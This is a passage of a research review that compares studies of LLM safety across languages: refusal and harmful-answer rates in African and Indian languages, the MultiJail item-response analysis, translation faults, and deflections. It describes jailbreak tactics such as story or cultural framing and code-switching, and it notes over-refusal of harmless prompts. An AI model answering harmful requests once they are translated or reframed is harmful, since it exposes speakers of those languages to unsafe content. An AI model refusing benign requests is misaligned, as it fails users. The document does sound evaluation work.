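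Most of the failures came from HarmBench's "contextual" prompts, which pair a request with a passage of text. Outside English, these produced 24 unsafe answers out of 125, compared with 11 out of 250 for the standard prompts. The longer text is easier to mistranslate and harder for a weak model to follow, and Gaikwad's test cannot separate the two effects. When Gaikwad kept only the prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed, the rates changed by at most 2.4 points. No speaker of the languages checked the labels.

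Gaikwad compares the 9.3% with the 79% from 2023 and suggests that two more years of safety training may explain the drop. The comparison is misleading because the 79% is the share of prompts that got a harmful answer in at least one of several languages. The average for a single language was 35%, but even that came from a different model, with different prompts, languages and judging, so the gap between it and the 9.3% is weak evidence of progress.

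*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested the same Llama model in Yoruba and found the opposite. Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-compliance rate was 23 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Its English rate must therefore have been at least 23%, whereas Gaikwad found no unsafe answers in English. *Red-Teaming* attributes the lower rate in Yoruba to the model's failure to understand the prompts.

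The same paper covers five other models and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had the largest increase for Yoruba, from 18% harmful answers in English to 41%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful answers less often than in English, by 7 percentage points in Yoruba and 1 point in Pidgin.

### Fourteen prompts in West African languages

A later Gemini model did far worse in a test of four West African languages. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, sent 14 harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026. The refusal rate was about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a language with around two million speakers.

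These figures measure refusals, so lower is worse. The English and African prompts differ in more than language. The English ones ask for something harmful outright. Faruna wrote the African-language prompts directly in each language and gave them a culturally familiar setting, such as folklore, traditional medicine or a scene with a royal authority. Faruna argues that speakers might naturally phrase requests this way and that a good model should recognise the same intent in both versions.

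That is a reasonable demand to make of a model, but it does not isolate the effect of language. Wrapping a harmful request in a story or a role is also a common jailbreak, and it works in English too. Faruna says that cultural framing raises compliance in English but that language matters more, without giving refusal rates for framed English prompts. Also testing English translations of the Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala prompts would have separated the effect of language from that of framing.

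The labels may exaggerate the drop too. The judge is a short program that looks for English phrases such as "I can't" and treats very short answers as likely refusals. Phrase-matching judges are unreliable even in English. If Gemini refused at length in Yoruba, the program would count the answer as compliance, a problem Faruna acknowledges.

With 14 prompts, a single answer shifts the rate by seven points, so the difference between Yoruba and Igbo amounts to less than one answer. Faruna also reports a score called Refusal Centroid Drift, the proportion of English refusals that disappear in another language. The formula is

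RCD(L) = 1 − R(L) / R(English)

where R is the refusal rate. For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90, or about 0.61. The paper prints 0.55, which is simply the difference between 90% and 35%, and it makes the same substitution for the other three languages. Despite its name, the score comes entirely from refusal rates and does not measure anything inside the model.

LSR shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes gave harmful answers to requests in these languages, and Faruna describes four of those answers individually. However, LSR does not give a reliable estimate of how much the languages themselves contributed.

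### Five Indian languages

*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompts in every language. Its benchmark, CompositeHarm, has 280 prompts, half from AttaQ, a set of adversarial English requests, and half from MM-SafetyBench, which covers harms such as hate speech and misinformation. A translation model put them into Hindi, Marathi, Assamese, Gujarati and Kannada, and students fluent in each language corrected the translations.

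The researchers tested three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, Meta's LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They used a larger Llama model to classify whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The table shows the averages for the three models, with the remaining answers in the last column.

| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
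| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |

The models' results in Hindi were close to those in English on both measures, though they refused slightly more often in Hindi. In Gujarati, refusals fell by 17.3 points and harmful answers rose by the same amount.

LLaMA-3-8B accounts for much of that rise. It gave harmful answers to more than 45% of the prompts in both Gujarati and Kannada. The three models averaged 22.0% in Gujarati, so the other two must have averaged less than 10.5%. Someone choosing between the models would learn more from their separate rates than from the average.

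Shukla and colleagues' results do not fit very well with their conclusion that safety weakens as a language gets further from English. Hindi, Marathi, Assamese and Gujarati are all Indo-Aryan languages, part of the same Indo-European family as English, while Kannada is Dravidian and unrelated to them. Yet Gujarati has the highest harmful rate, more than three times that of Hindi. The amount of training text, translation quality and some oddity of LLaMA-3 could all be involved.

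The last column points to a problem with the whole test. More than half of the English answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Shukla and colleagues treat such answers in the Indian languages as another sign of failing safety and say they are much less common in English, but their own figures show the same share in English and Gujarati. They also mention that the MM-SafetyBench prompts mostly led to made-up or misdirected responses, so this half of the benchmark may be a poor measure of refusal in any language.

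### Models with little or no gap

Some newer results are reassuring. On translated WildGuardMix prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time in English, Amharic, Bengali and nine other languages. Another open model, Olmo-32B, gave unsafe answers to the same prompts 4.1% of the time in English and 15.6% in Bengali. Bad translation may have contributed to Olmo's failures, but the other two models handled the same prompts safely.

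Models also tend to do well in languages with plenty of text. In *Schützen* (2026), a benchmark for Bulgarian and German, almost all of the 15 models gave safe answers to more than 95% of the prompts. Claude 3.7 reached 99.92% in both languages. Overall, answers were slightly safer in German than in Bulgarian.

Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of commercial models on MultiJail and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages.

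### What developers report

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a long document that includes safety results. These cards could fill many of the gaps left by outside studies, because developers can test their newest models before release and have far larger budgets than an individual researcher.

Anthropic tests harmful and benign requests separately in its card for Claude Sonnet 5. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless answers to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models.

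Overall rates like these can hide poor safety in one language. Suppose a developer tests a model equally in seven languages, and it answers safely 99.5% of the time in six of them but only 93% in the seventh. The overall rate would be 98.6%, but speakers of the seventh language would get unsafe answers 14 times as often as the others. Bengali speakers would need both rates for Bengali and a description of how the developer made the prompts.

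In the cards, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 both handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat website, than through the bare programming interface. The website adds safety instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Researchers often test models without such instructions, as Gaikwad did with Llama, so they may find higher rates of harmful answers than people would get from a finished product. Those rates may still be accurate for the services that many smaller companies build on a bare model. Only a test in Yoruba could show whether the instructions help as much in Yoruba as in English.

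The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages. The brief covers multilingual testing for the most dangerous kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

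The brief also describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with government bodies from Japan, Kenya, France and elsewhere, that used more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. Model judges disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has an enormous amount of text online, so a developer that publishes rates by language would need people to check the labels even in languages its models handle well.

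### How old are the tested models?

LLaMA-3-8B, the model behind much of the rise in CompositeHarm, dates from April 2024. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini followed that July. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss are from late 2024 or 2025. If Migone's paper uses the answers that Welo Data had collected by November 2025, its ten models were at least eleven months old when the paper appeared on 19 October 2026. Three weeks later, Anthropic released its latest model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

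The safety of old models still matters to the people who use them. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, run it on a laptop and keep using it for years, and later safety training won't change those copies. But its failures in Swahili are poor evidence of how safe the current version of Claude or ChatGPT is.

A newer model can also be safer in every language while the gap between English and some other languages widens. Neuwinger and colleagues tested two generations of Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland. From Apertus-8B to Apertus 1.5-8B, the rate of unsafe answers to translated prompts fell from 6.3% to 2.0% in English and from 7.7% to 2.3% in Bengali. In Amharic it fell only from 7.8% to 6.7%, so the gap with English grew from 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

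## Is the model, the language or the translation to blame?

Apertus 1.5-8B may have a 4.7-point gap between English and Amharic because this particular model is less safe in Amharic, because all current models have trouble with Amharic, or because translation changed the meaning of a few prompts. The two rates alone are not enough to tell which.

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford tried to separate the effects of model, language and translation with a statistical method from educational testing. They sent the 315 MultiJail prompts, in English and the set's nine other languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most were smaller, cheaper models such as GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran nearly every model at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations, and sent each prompt to each configuration ten times. GPT-5.2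 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers reduced the scores to safe or unsafe, which gave them about 1.9 million labelled answers.

### From exam questions to harmful requests

A pupil who gets 60% in an exam may be weak, or the exam may be hard. Item response theory estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the full table of who got which question right. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. They treated each model as a pupil, each prompt as a question and a safe answer as a correct one. In the version they used, the chance of a safe answer is

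P(safe) = σ(α(θ − β))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the prompt's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a safe answer is 50%, and it rises as ability pulls ahead. The third quantity, α, is the prompt's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises. A prompt with an α near zero gets much the same mix of answers from careful models and careless ones, so it is of little use for comparing them.

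Zhang and colleagues add three terms for language:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Symbol | What it stands for | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | general tendency to answer safely | configuration |
| δ | extra safety, or lack of it, in one language | configuration and language |
| β | how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English | prompt |
| γ | how much harder a language makes prompts in general | language |
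| τ | how much harder one prompt is in one language, beyond γ | prompt and language |
| α | how sharply the prompt separates safe configurations from unsafe ones | prompt |

The researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero for English, so these terms measure departures from English. All three can be negative in other languages, and about 41% of the τ values were. In those cases, the prompt was easier to answer safely in the other language than its English difficulty and the language's general effect would predict.

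In an illustrative case with α = 1, θ = 0.92, δ = 0 and β = −2, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(0.92 + 2) = σ(2.92), or about 0.95. Translating the prompt into a language with γ = 0.2, where this particular prompt has τ = 0.58, lowers the chance to σ(2.92 − 0.78) = σ(2.14), or about 0.89. The chance of an unsafe answer roughly doubles, from 5% to 10.5%. Most of the increase comes from τ, which is specific to this prompt and would not affect the rest of the test.

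The same shift can produce a large or small change in percentage points. If the prompt were much harder, with β = 0.92, the model would answer it safely half the time in English. Subtracting the same 0.78 would raise the share of unsafe answers from 50% to 69%, an increase of 19 points instead of five. A benchmark of hard prompts can therefore show a much wider gap between two languages than a benchmark of easy ones, even if the language affects the model in the same way.

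### Anchor prompts

The answers alone cannot separate γ from τ in the equation. If every prompt is harder by 0.5 in Bengali than in English, setting γ to 0.5 and every τ to zero fits the answers perfectly, but so does setting γ to zero and every τ to 0.5. In the first solution the extra difficulty comes from the language, and in the second it comes from 315 separate prompts.

Zhang and colleagues settle this with anchor prompts, whose relative difficulty seems to change little between languages. They hold τ close to zero for these prompts, so any extra difficulty the anchors have in Bengali counts towards γ. The other prompts can then be compared with the anchors. Exam boards do something similar when they compare two versions of a test using questions that work the same way in both.

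The researchers looked for anchors, which are prompts that behave alike in all ten languages, but the usual procedures found none once prompts that nearly every configuration passed or failed had been removed. They settled for the 40 prompts that shifted least. To test this method, they simulated answers in which they knew which prompts were stable. When the simulated shifts resembled those in the real data, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen anchors were unstable, depending on how common unstable prompts were, compared with 10% to 50% if anchors were chosen at random. But when half of all prompts had become harder in translation and none had become easier, 60% of the anchors were unstable, which is worse than chance. Unstable anchors would make problems with particular prompts look like a general effect of the language.

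Even with perfect anchors, γ does not isolate the effect of the language from that of the models. Nothing about Bengali itself makes a request for stolen card numbers harder to refuse. If all five developers did too little safety training in Bengali, every configuration would do worse, and this shared failing would appear in γ as language difficulty. Consistently stilted translation would have a similar effect. The prompt-specific τ can also have several causes, such as a mistranslated word, a reference that means little to Bengali speakers, or a concept that models understand poorly in Bengali.

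The equation also gives each prompt the same discrimination in every language, which is doubtful. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted similar equations to over 100 open models on a translated maths test and a translated general-knowledge test. On a scale where 1 means that items keep exactly the same order in every language, the maths items scored 0.54 when ordered by difficulty and 0.19 when ordered by discrimination. In Zhang and colleagues' own checks, the average non-anchor prompt separated strong configurations from weak ones differently in 5.6 of the nine other languages. Some of what appears as τ may therefore be a change in discrimination, α.

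Large shifts in the difficulty of individual questions also occur outside safety benchmarks. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, Dhar and colleagues found that 48% of the maths problems and 32% of the general-knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. In Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. Refusal training has little to do with arithmetic, so an odd response to a prompt in Swahili is weak evidence of a gap in the model's safety training.

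### Is safety one ability?

Using a single θ for each configuration means assuming that a model good at refusing one kind of harmful request is also good at refusing others. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption across MultiJail's 18 categories of harm and found that it mostly held.

On other benchmarks, a single ability does not fully account for the differences between models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined how 81 models had answered HarmBench. They could predict hidden answers much better if they gave each model three abilities rather than one: for plain requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and copyright. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models across their eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%.

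These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because MultiJail consists almost entirely of short, bare requests and so reveals little about whether a model handles some formats better than others. Its θ probably measures how readily a model refuses that kind of request.

A high θ is not always good for users. In the eight-benchmark study, models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to refuse more harmless requests. Their ability on those benchmarks had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with their ability on a test of over-refusal. MultiJail has no matching set of harmless prompts, so a model that became stricter about everything in Thai would look safer in Thai.

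### How much does the language alone predict?

Zhang and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict which were safe. They scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen safe answer got a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Predictions based on language alone scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. The full equation scored 0.94, or 0.89 without τ. When the researchers withheld every answer in one language and fitted the equation to the other nine, it still scored 0.875 on average. A configuration's general safety and a prompt's general difficulty therefore predict most of the results in a language the equation wasn't fitted to. Including the prompt-specific gaps usefully improves the predictions.

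This result is less favourable to the equation when the missing data belong to a model family. When one developer's models were left out of the fitting, the equation scored 0.83 on them. A lookup of how often other developers' models had answered the same prompt safely in the same language scored 0.86. The lookup would therefore be slightly better for predicting how a new developer's model will behave in Javanese.

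The prompt-specific gaps are also hard to predict from language and harm category, which together explained only 8.2% of their variation. A tester could not have identified the worst prompts from knowing, for example, that weapons requests are a problem and Javanese is a low-resource language.

Low-resource languages did fairly regularly make the models less consistent. Over the ten repeats, more prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese got a mixture of safe and unsafe answers. A test that sends each prompt once, as many do, is therefore least reliable in the languages where researchers have the fewest other results to compare it with.

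Language predicts so little on its own partly because its effect differs from model to model. Some configurations were less safe in Bengali than in English and others were safer, so the differences partly cancel when the answers are pooled.

### Models that were less safe in English

For 22 of the 61 configurations, English was the least safe of the ten languages, worse even than Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. These 22 configurations include all those of xAI's Grok and of DeepSeek.

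English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, but 20 of those 22 come from five Grok and DeepSeek models, each tested at four settings. These repeated tests add little independent evidence, because changing a model's randomness altered its estimated safety very little. The proportion is similar when each model counts once, with English the least safe language for 6 of 16.

The difference is large for Grok. The table pools all 16 Grok configurations. The last column excludes answers that showed the model had not understood the language and requests that xAI's system had blocked.

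| Language | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers after exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Most of this comes from versions of Grok that answer without reasoning first. They gave unsafe answers 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the versions that reason first.

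Grok's results don't show that it protects Bengali speakers well. Its Bengali rate is almost identical to the 12.7% that Deng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023, when GPT-4's English rate was under 1%. The two studies used different judges, so the match may be a coincidence, but Grok differs from other models in its English rate.

In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on 3,100 cases based on China's safety requirements for generative AI. They report that unsafe rates, averaged over the two models, were 21.7 percentage points higher in English than in Chinese. Nearly all of that gap comes from R1, whose unsafe rates were 54% to 69% in English and 15% to 28% in Chinese. Averaging over the four scored categories gives a gap of about 40 points for R1 and under four for V3, which was slightly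 safer in English in one category, commercial misconduct. The test compares English with only one other high-resource language, and its categories come from Chinese rules that a Chinese developer has good reason to train for. The results support the reversal for DeepSeek but are weak evidence about low-resource languages such as Swahili.

The other study, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), compares scores on 670 English prompts with scores on the full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages, where a score of 1 would be perfectly safe. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.45 in English and 0.48 on the full set, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 and 0.52. Since a quarter of the full set is English, each model scored about 0.04 higher in the other three languages than in English. Grok 4.3, a later model than those in the Stanford study, scored 0.72 on both. Newer versions of Grok may no longer show the reversal, or it may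 depend on the languages and prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the more familiar pattern, scoring 0.65 in English and 0.53 on the full set.

### Could the reversal be a measurement error?

If the judge labelled confused replies safe, Javanese could look safer than English simply because Grok understood it less well. Zhang and colleagues used a second model to find answers in which Grok had failed to understand the language. It found 2,040 in Javanese, about 4% of the total, compared with 288 in English. Removing them changed every rate by less than one percentage point, as the table shows. Even if Grok had given a harmful answer every time it misunderstood a Javanese prompt, its unsafe rate in Javanese would have been about 19.5%, still below the English rate.

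This check catches only outright failures to understand, so an answer that engages with the request but does it badly counts as genuine. Such answers could matter, judging by *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), which tested two small open models on requests wrapped in long role-play scenarios. Even when the models did not refuse, the judge gave their answers lower harmfulness scores outside English, on average 51 out of 100 instead of 73 for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes this to the models following the scenarios less competently. It also notes that a limit on answer length cut off more of the non-English answers, because other scripts need more tokens, and a truncated answer seems less harmful. MultiJail's requests are short, so the effect on Grok may be smaller, but some of its apparent safety in Bengali could still come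 from answering badly.

Mislabelling is another possible cause. Two people scored 300 of the answers and agreed with GPT-5.2's labels on 93% and 97% of them. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4.5 Sonnet changed the unsafe rate of one Grok configuration by at most 3.8 points, while the gap between English and Bengali for all Grok configurations is nearly ten points. But that rate pools all ten languages, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The three model judges disagreed more often in Javanese (16.0% of answers) and Bengali (11.6%) than in English (9.5%). Labelling errors could change the size of the reversal but probably wouldn't remove it.

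MultiJail's prompts were written in English, so their wording may be better at getting harmful answers in English than in translation. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely because they found the same reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, the larger set from 2023. They describe XSafety's prompts as English-authored, but Wang and colleagues translated most of them from Chinese, which makes the result stronger evidence than Zhang and colleagues realised.

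All the models also received the same prompts, so a fault in the prompts would not easily explain why Grok and DeepSeek reversed while most of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google configurations did not. A difference in how the developers trained the models seems more likely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may strike different balances between helpfulness and safety, but they acknowledge that they cannot explain the mechanism. They tested every model through a company's interface, by necessity or by choice, so they could not examine the models' internals for a cause.

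### Faults in MultiJail's translations

Later researchers have tended to trust MultiJail's human translations. For example, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the set and describes its prompts as manually verified by native speakers.

Zhang and colleagues asked one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate all 315 translations into their language from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). Of the 945 translations, 40 scored 1 or 2, which means errors obscured or changed the meaning. Another 66 had noticeable faults, such as clumsy grammar or a partly lost tone. Together, these 106 translations make up 11% of the total.

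That figure does not amount to an 11% failure rate against the 97% pass rate that Deng and colleagues aimed for, because the 2026 scale penalises awkward phrasing and raters had to choose the lower score when unsure. The 40 seriously flawed translations are 4.2% of the total, not much more than the 3% that the original target allowed. Each language also had only one rater, and nobody rated Swahili or Javanese, where bad translations would be a particular concern.

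A few mistranslations did coincide with very large safety gaps. Of the 50 rated prompts with the most extreme τ, six were seriously mistranslated, when about two would be expected by chance. All six were in Bengali or Chinese. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became a question about warming one up. Illegal drugs were translated as medicine. In both languages, a slang term for spiking a drink was lost, leaving a question about drinking somebody else's. A question about attacking a country with nuclear weapons became one about letting a country build them.

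For 57% of the Bengali car prompts, the judge labelled the models' answers unsafe. The models may have guessed what the writer meant, since the sentence still mentions an alarm, or the judge may have marked harmless answers as harmful. In either case, the result would not be good evidence that refusal training fails in Bengali.

The same car request produced seven of the study's 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. It also distorts the comparison between topics. Among the 100 largest gaps, Zhang and colleagues found that theft had the highest average τ, at 4.02, while discrimination averaged 2.17. They connect this with earlier work in which physical concepts carried over between languages less well than abstract ones. But 18 of the 100 gaps involve theft, and at least eight of those come from the car request (the seven above and the Chinese version, whose τ was also large enough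 to be included). Without these eight, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below discrimination. The claim about theft therefore depends largely on this one prompt, though the evidence on weapons and fraud does not.

Bad translation may not explain all of the car request's gaps. The request had a τ of 7.9 in Thai, nearly as high as in Bengali, but the Thai translation had none of the six serious errors.

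Some of the English originals are also poor test items. One asks how to stop criminals using the writer's credit card details, which is a reasonable question. When GPT-5.2 rated the English prompts on their wording alone, it classed 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless. A model that refuses one of these prompts fails the user but is labelled "safe", just as if it had refused a request for a weapon. This ambiguity makes MultiJail a poorer measure of harmful compliance in every language, including English, but it was not measurably related to τ, so it does not explain the differences between languages.

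### Why translation quality explains so little of the variation

Despite the errors in this set, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in τ across all the prompts. Zhang and colleagues estimated quality with four automatic measures and found a correlation with τ of around −0.10, which gives 1% when squared. The correlation was −0.01 with the native speakers' ratings and about −0.02 on XSafety.

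Even with the 1% figure, bad translation can seriously affect individual prompts. The 40 badly translated prompts had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.125 for the good ones. In the earlier illustrative example, lowering τ from 0.58 to 0.125 would reduce the share of unsafe answers from 10.5% to 6.9%. But most of the variance is among the other 905 prompts, and the 40 bad translations cannot explain it. Correcting the worst translations would therefore remove some striking results from MultiJail but leave most of the prompt-specific gaps.

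The 1% figure may be too low, because noisy measures of quality weaken any correlation. The automatic scores agreed only loosely with the native speakers: the average correlation was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. A general score for similarity or fluency can miss an error that matters for safety. For example, the Bengali sentence about warming up a car differs from the correct one by little more than a verb, but most of the harmful meaning is in that verb.

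The τ values are fairly steady. When the researchers split the data in half and estimated each gap twice, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90. The list of the worst prompts is less stable when the reference language changes. The researchers refitted the equation with each of the other nine languages in place of English, and any two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared about 55 entries on average. That is far more than chance would give, but a place on the list still isn't proof that a prompt is unusually dangerous in Javanese, since the gap partly depends on how models handle the English version.

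### Good translations of American references

Translation quality explains little, but a prompt's subject might explain more. The native speakers looked at 30 prompts with a perfect translation score and an extreme τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Several of these involved American institutions or people, with requests about Social Security numbers, the FBI's powers of extradition and the home address of a financier little known in Thailand. In five of the 12, the words were right but the request seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English.

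Cultural mismatch could affect what a model learns to refuse. English text is full of warnings about sharing Social Security numbers, so a model has many chances to learn that a request for someone's number is suspicious. A Bengali translation can name the number correctly, but Bengali speakers seldom discuss it, so models may rarely have seen it in Bengali text. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation and present cultural mismatch only as a plausible contributor to the outliers.

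Their sample could not support a much stronger conclusion. The speakers identified a mismatch in 12 of the 30 outliers, so the true share among such outliers could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. Judging whether a concept is foreign also depends a good deal on the individual speaker. For example, one of the listed mismatches is an insulting question about people in India, which the researchers say will affect readers differently depending on their ethnicity.

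The more serious problem is that the speakers examined only prompts with extreme gaps. MultiJail is full of American references, so many of its well-translated prompts with no gap may contain them too. To test whether the references matter, the speakers would need to judge a second group of prompts with τ near zero, without knowing which group each prompt came from. If they found mismatches in 40% of those as well, cultural references would explain none of the difference.

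## Did the model refuse, comply or fail to understand?

A model that handles a language poorly may misunderstand a harmful request and answer a different question or produce nonsense. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a model that repeated itself, copied the prompt and invented content in Twi, a language of Ghana. Many benchmarks have no label for deflections, which are answers that neither refuse nor comply.

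### What two labels hide

Each response is classed as a harmful answer, a refusal or a deflection. A benchmark that counts only harmful answers scores deflections as safe, like refusals, while one that counts only refusals scores them as failures, like harmful answers. Deflections therefore make a model look safer on the first benchmark and more dangerous on the second.

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests in English and complies with 20. In Yoruba it refuses 50, complies with 20 and misunderstands 30. The harmful-compliance rate is 20% in both languages, but the share of requests the model fails to refuse is 20% in English and 50% in Yoruba. Neither measure shows what the model would do if it understood the 30 requests it misunderstood. It might refuse them all or comply with them all, so its harmful-compliance rate in Yoruba could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

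*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* avoids the problem by having native speakers score harm and comprehension separately. The models refused up to 69% of prompts in English but as few as 0% in Yoruba, which the paper attributes to a failure to understand. Aya 101, a model built to cover 101 languages, had a comprehension rate of only 28% in Yoruba.

Misunderstanding can also make a model look safe in a language with plenty of text. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a French prompt that told a model not to discuss space travel and then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed moon landing. The model passed the test because it wrongly decoded the question as one about the world's largest country.

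### Three labels in seven African languages

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, label every answer as refused, jailbroken (meaning harmful) or deflected. Their benchmark covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Kiswahili (Swahili), Yoruba and isiXhosa, and has five sets of prompts:

| Set | Prompts | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Translated, harmful | 100 | JailbreakBench's harmful requests, with Western references kept |
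| Translated, benign | 100 | JailbreakBench's harmless requests on the same topics |
| Culturally adapted | 100 | the harmful requests with African names and institutions |
| African-authored | 343 | new requests by writers in Nigeria, in English, then translated and localized |
| Code-switched | 343 | the African-authored requests in a mixture of English and the African language |

In the adapted set, for example, a request about cheating in online exams becomes one about how schools cheat in Uganda's national exams. The African-authored set includes mobile-money scams and mob justice. Its writers did not see JailbreakBench, so that they would not copy its style.

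Native speakers corrected machine translations for the first four sets. For the code-switched set, a model drafted the mixed sentences and a bilingual speaker rewrote any that sounded unnatural. The researchers did not make a code-switched set for isiXhosa.

The African-authored prompts were also filtered with GPT-5.2 to remove those it "trivially refused". This makes the set harder, particularly for GPT-5.2, although that model still refused 83.1% of the remaining prompts in English.

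### Where the refusals went

The main test used the three harmful sets without code-switching or a jailbreak wrapper, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table gives results for nine of the 16 models. The figures weight the three sets equally, and those for African languages are averages over six languages, excluding isiXhosa.

| Model | English: refused | English: harmful | English: deflected | African languages: refused | African languages: harmful | African languages: deflected |
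|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3% | 39.9% | 3.8% | 17.8% | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 16.5% | 4.5% | 60.7% | 23.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 83.1% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| Grok-4 | 72.1% | 23.1% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 2.1% | 21.9% | 53.6% | 2.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0% | 13.9% | 5.0% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 9.4% | 7.3% | 63.4% | 10.8% | 25.8% |
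| DeepSeek-3.2 | 83.0% | 11.4% | 5.6% | 61.1% | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.8% | 26.1% | 9.1% | 75.5% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Average of all 16 | 78.1% | 15.8% | 6.1% | 62.7% | 17.2% | 20.1% |

On average, the refusal rate was 15.4 percentage points lower in other languages than in English, but the rate of harmful answers was only 1.4 points higher. Deflections accounted for the other 14 points.

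GPT-3.5 is the extreme case. Its refusals fell from 56.3% in English to 17.8% in the African languages, while its harmful-compliance rate hardly changed. A benchmark that counted only harmful answers would therefore give it about the same safety score in both. If we leave out deflections and count only harmful answers and refusals, the harmful share rises from 41% to 68%. This is only a rough guide to how the model treats requests it understands, because those may be easier or harder to refuse than the ones it misunderstands.

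GPT-5.2's refusal rate fell by 7.6 points, with harmful answers and deflections making up almost equal shares of the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5's results were more worrying because its refusals fell by nearly half and its harmful answers more than doubled. Grok-4 instead complied less often in the African languages. Zhang and colleagues also found Grok models that complied less often outside English, and the difference remained after they checked whether the models had failed to understand.

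A model may also deflect a prompt it understands. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English prompts, and it surely understands English. The judge's instructions define a deflection as an "irrelevant, incomplete, or evasive" answer, so a model that understands a request and changes the subject would count as deflecting. The increase in the deflection rate from English to another language is therefore a better sign of misunderstanding than the rate itself.

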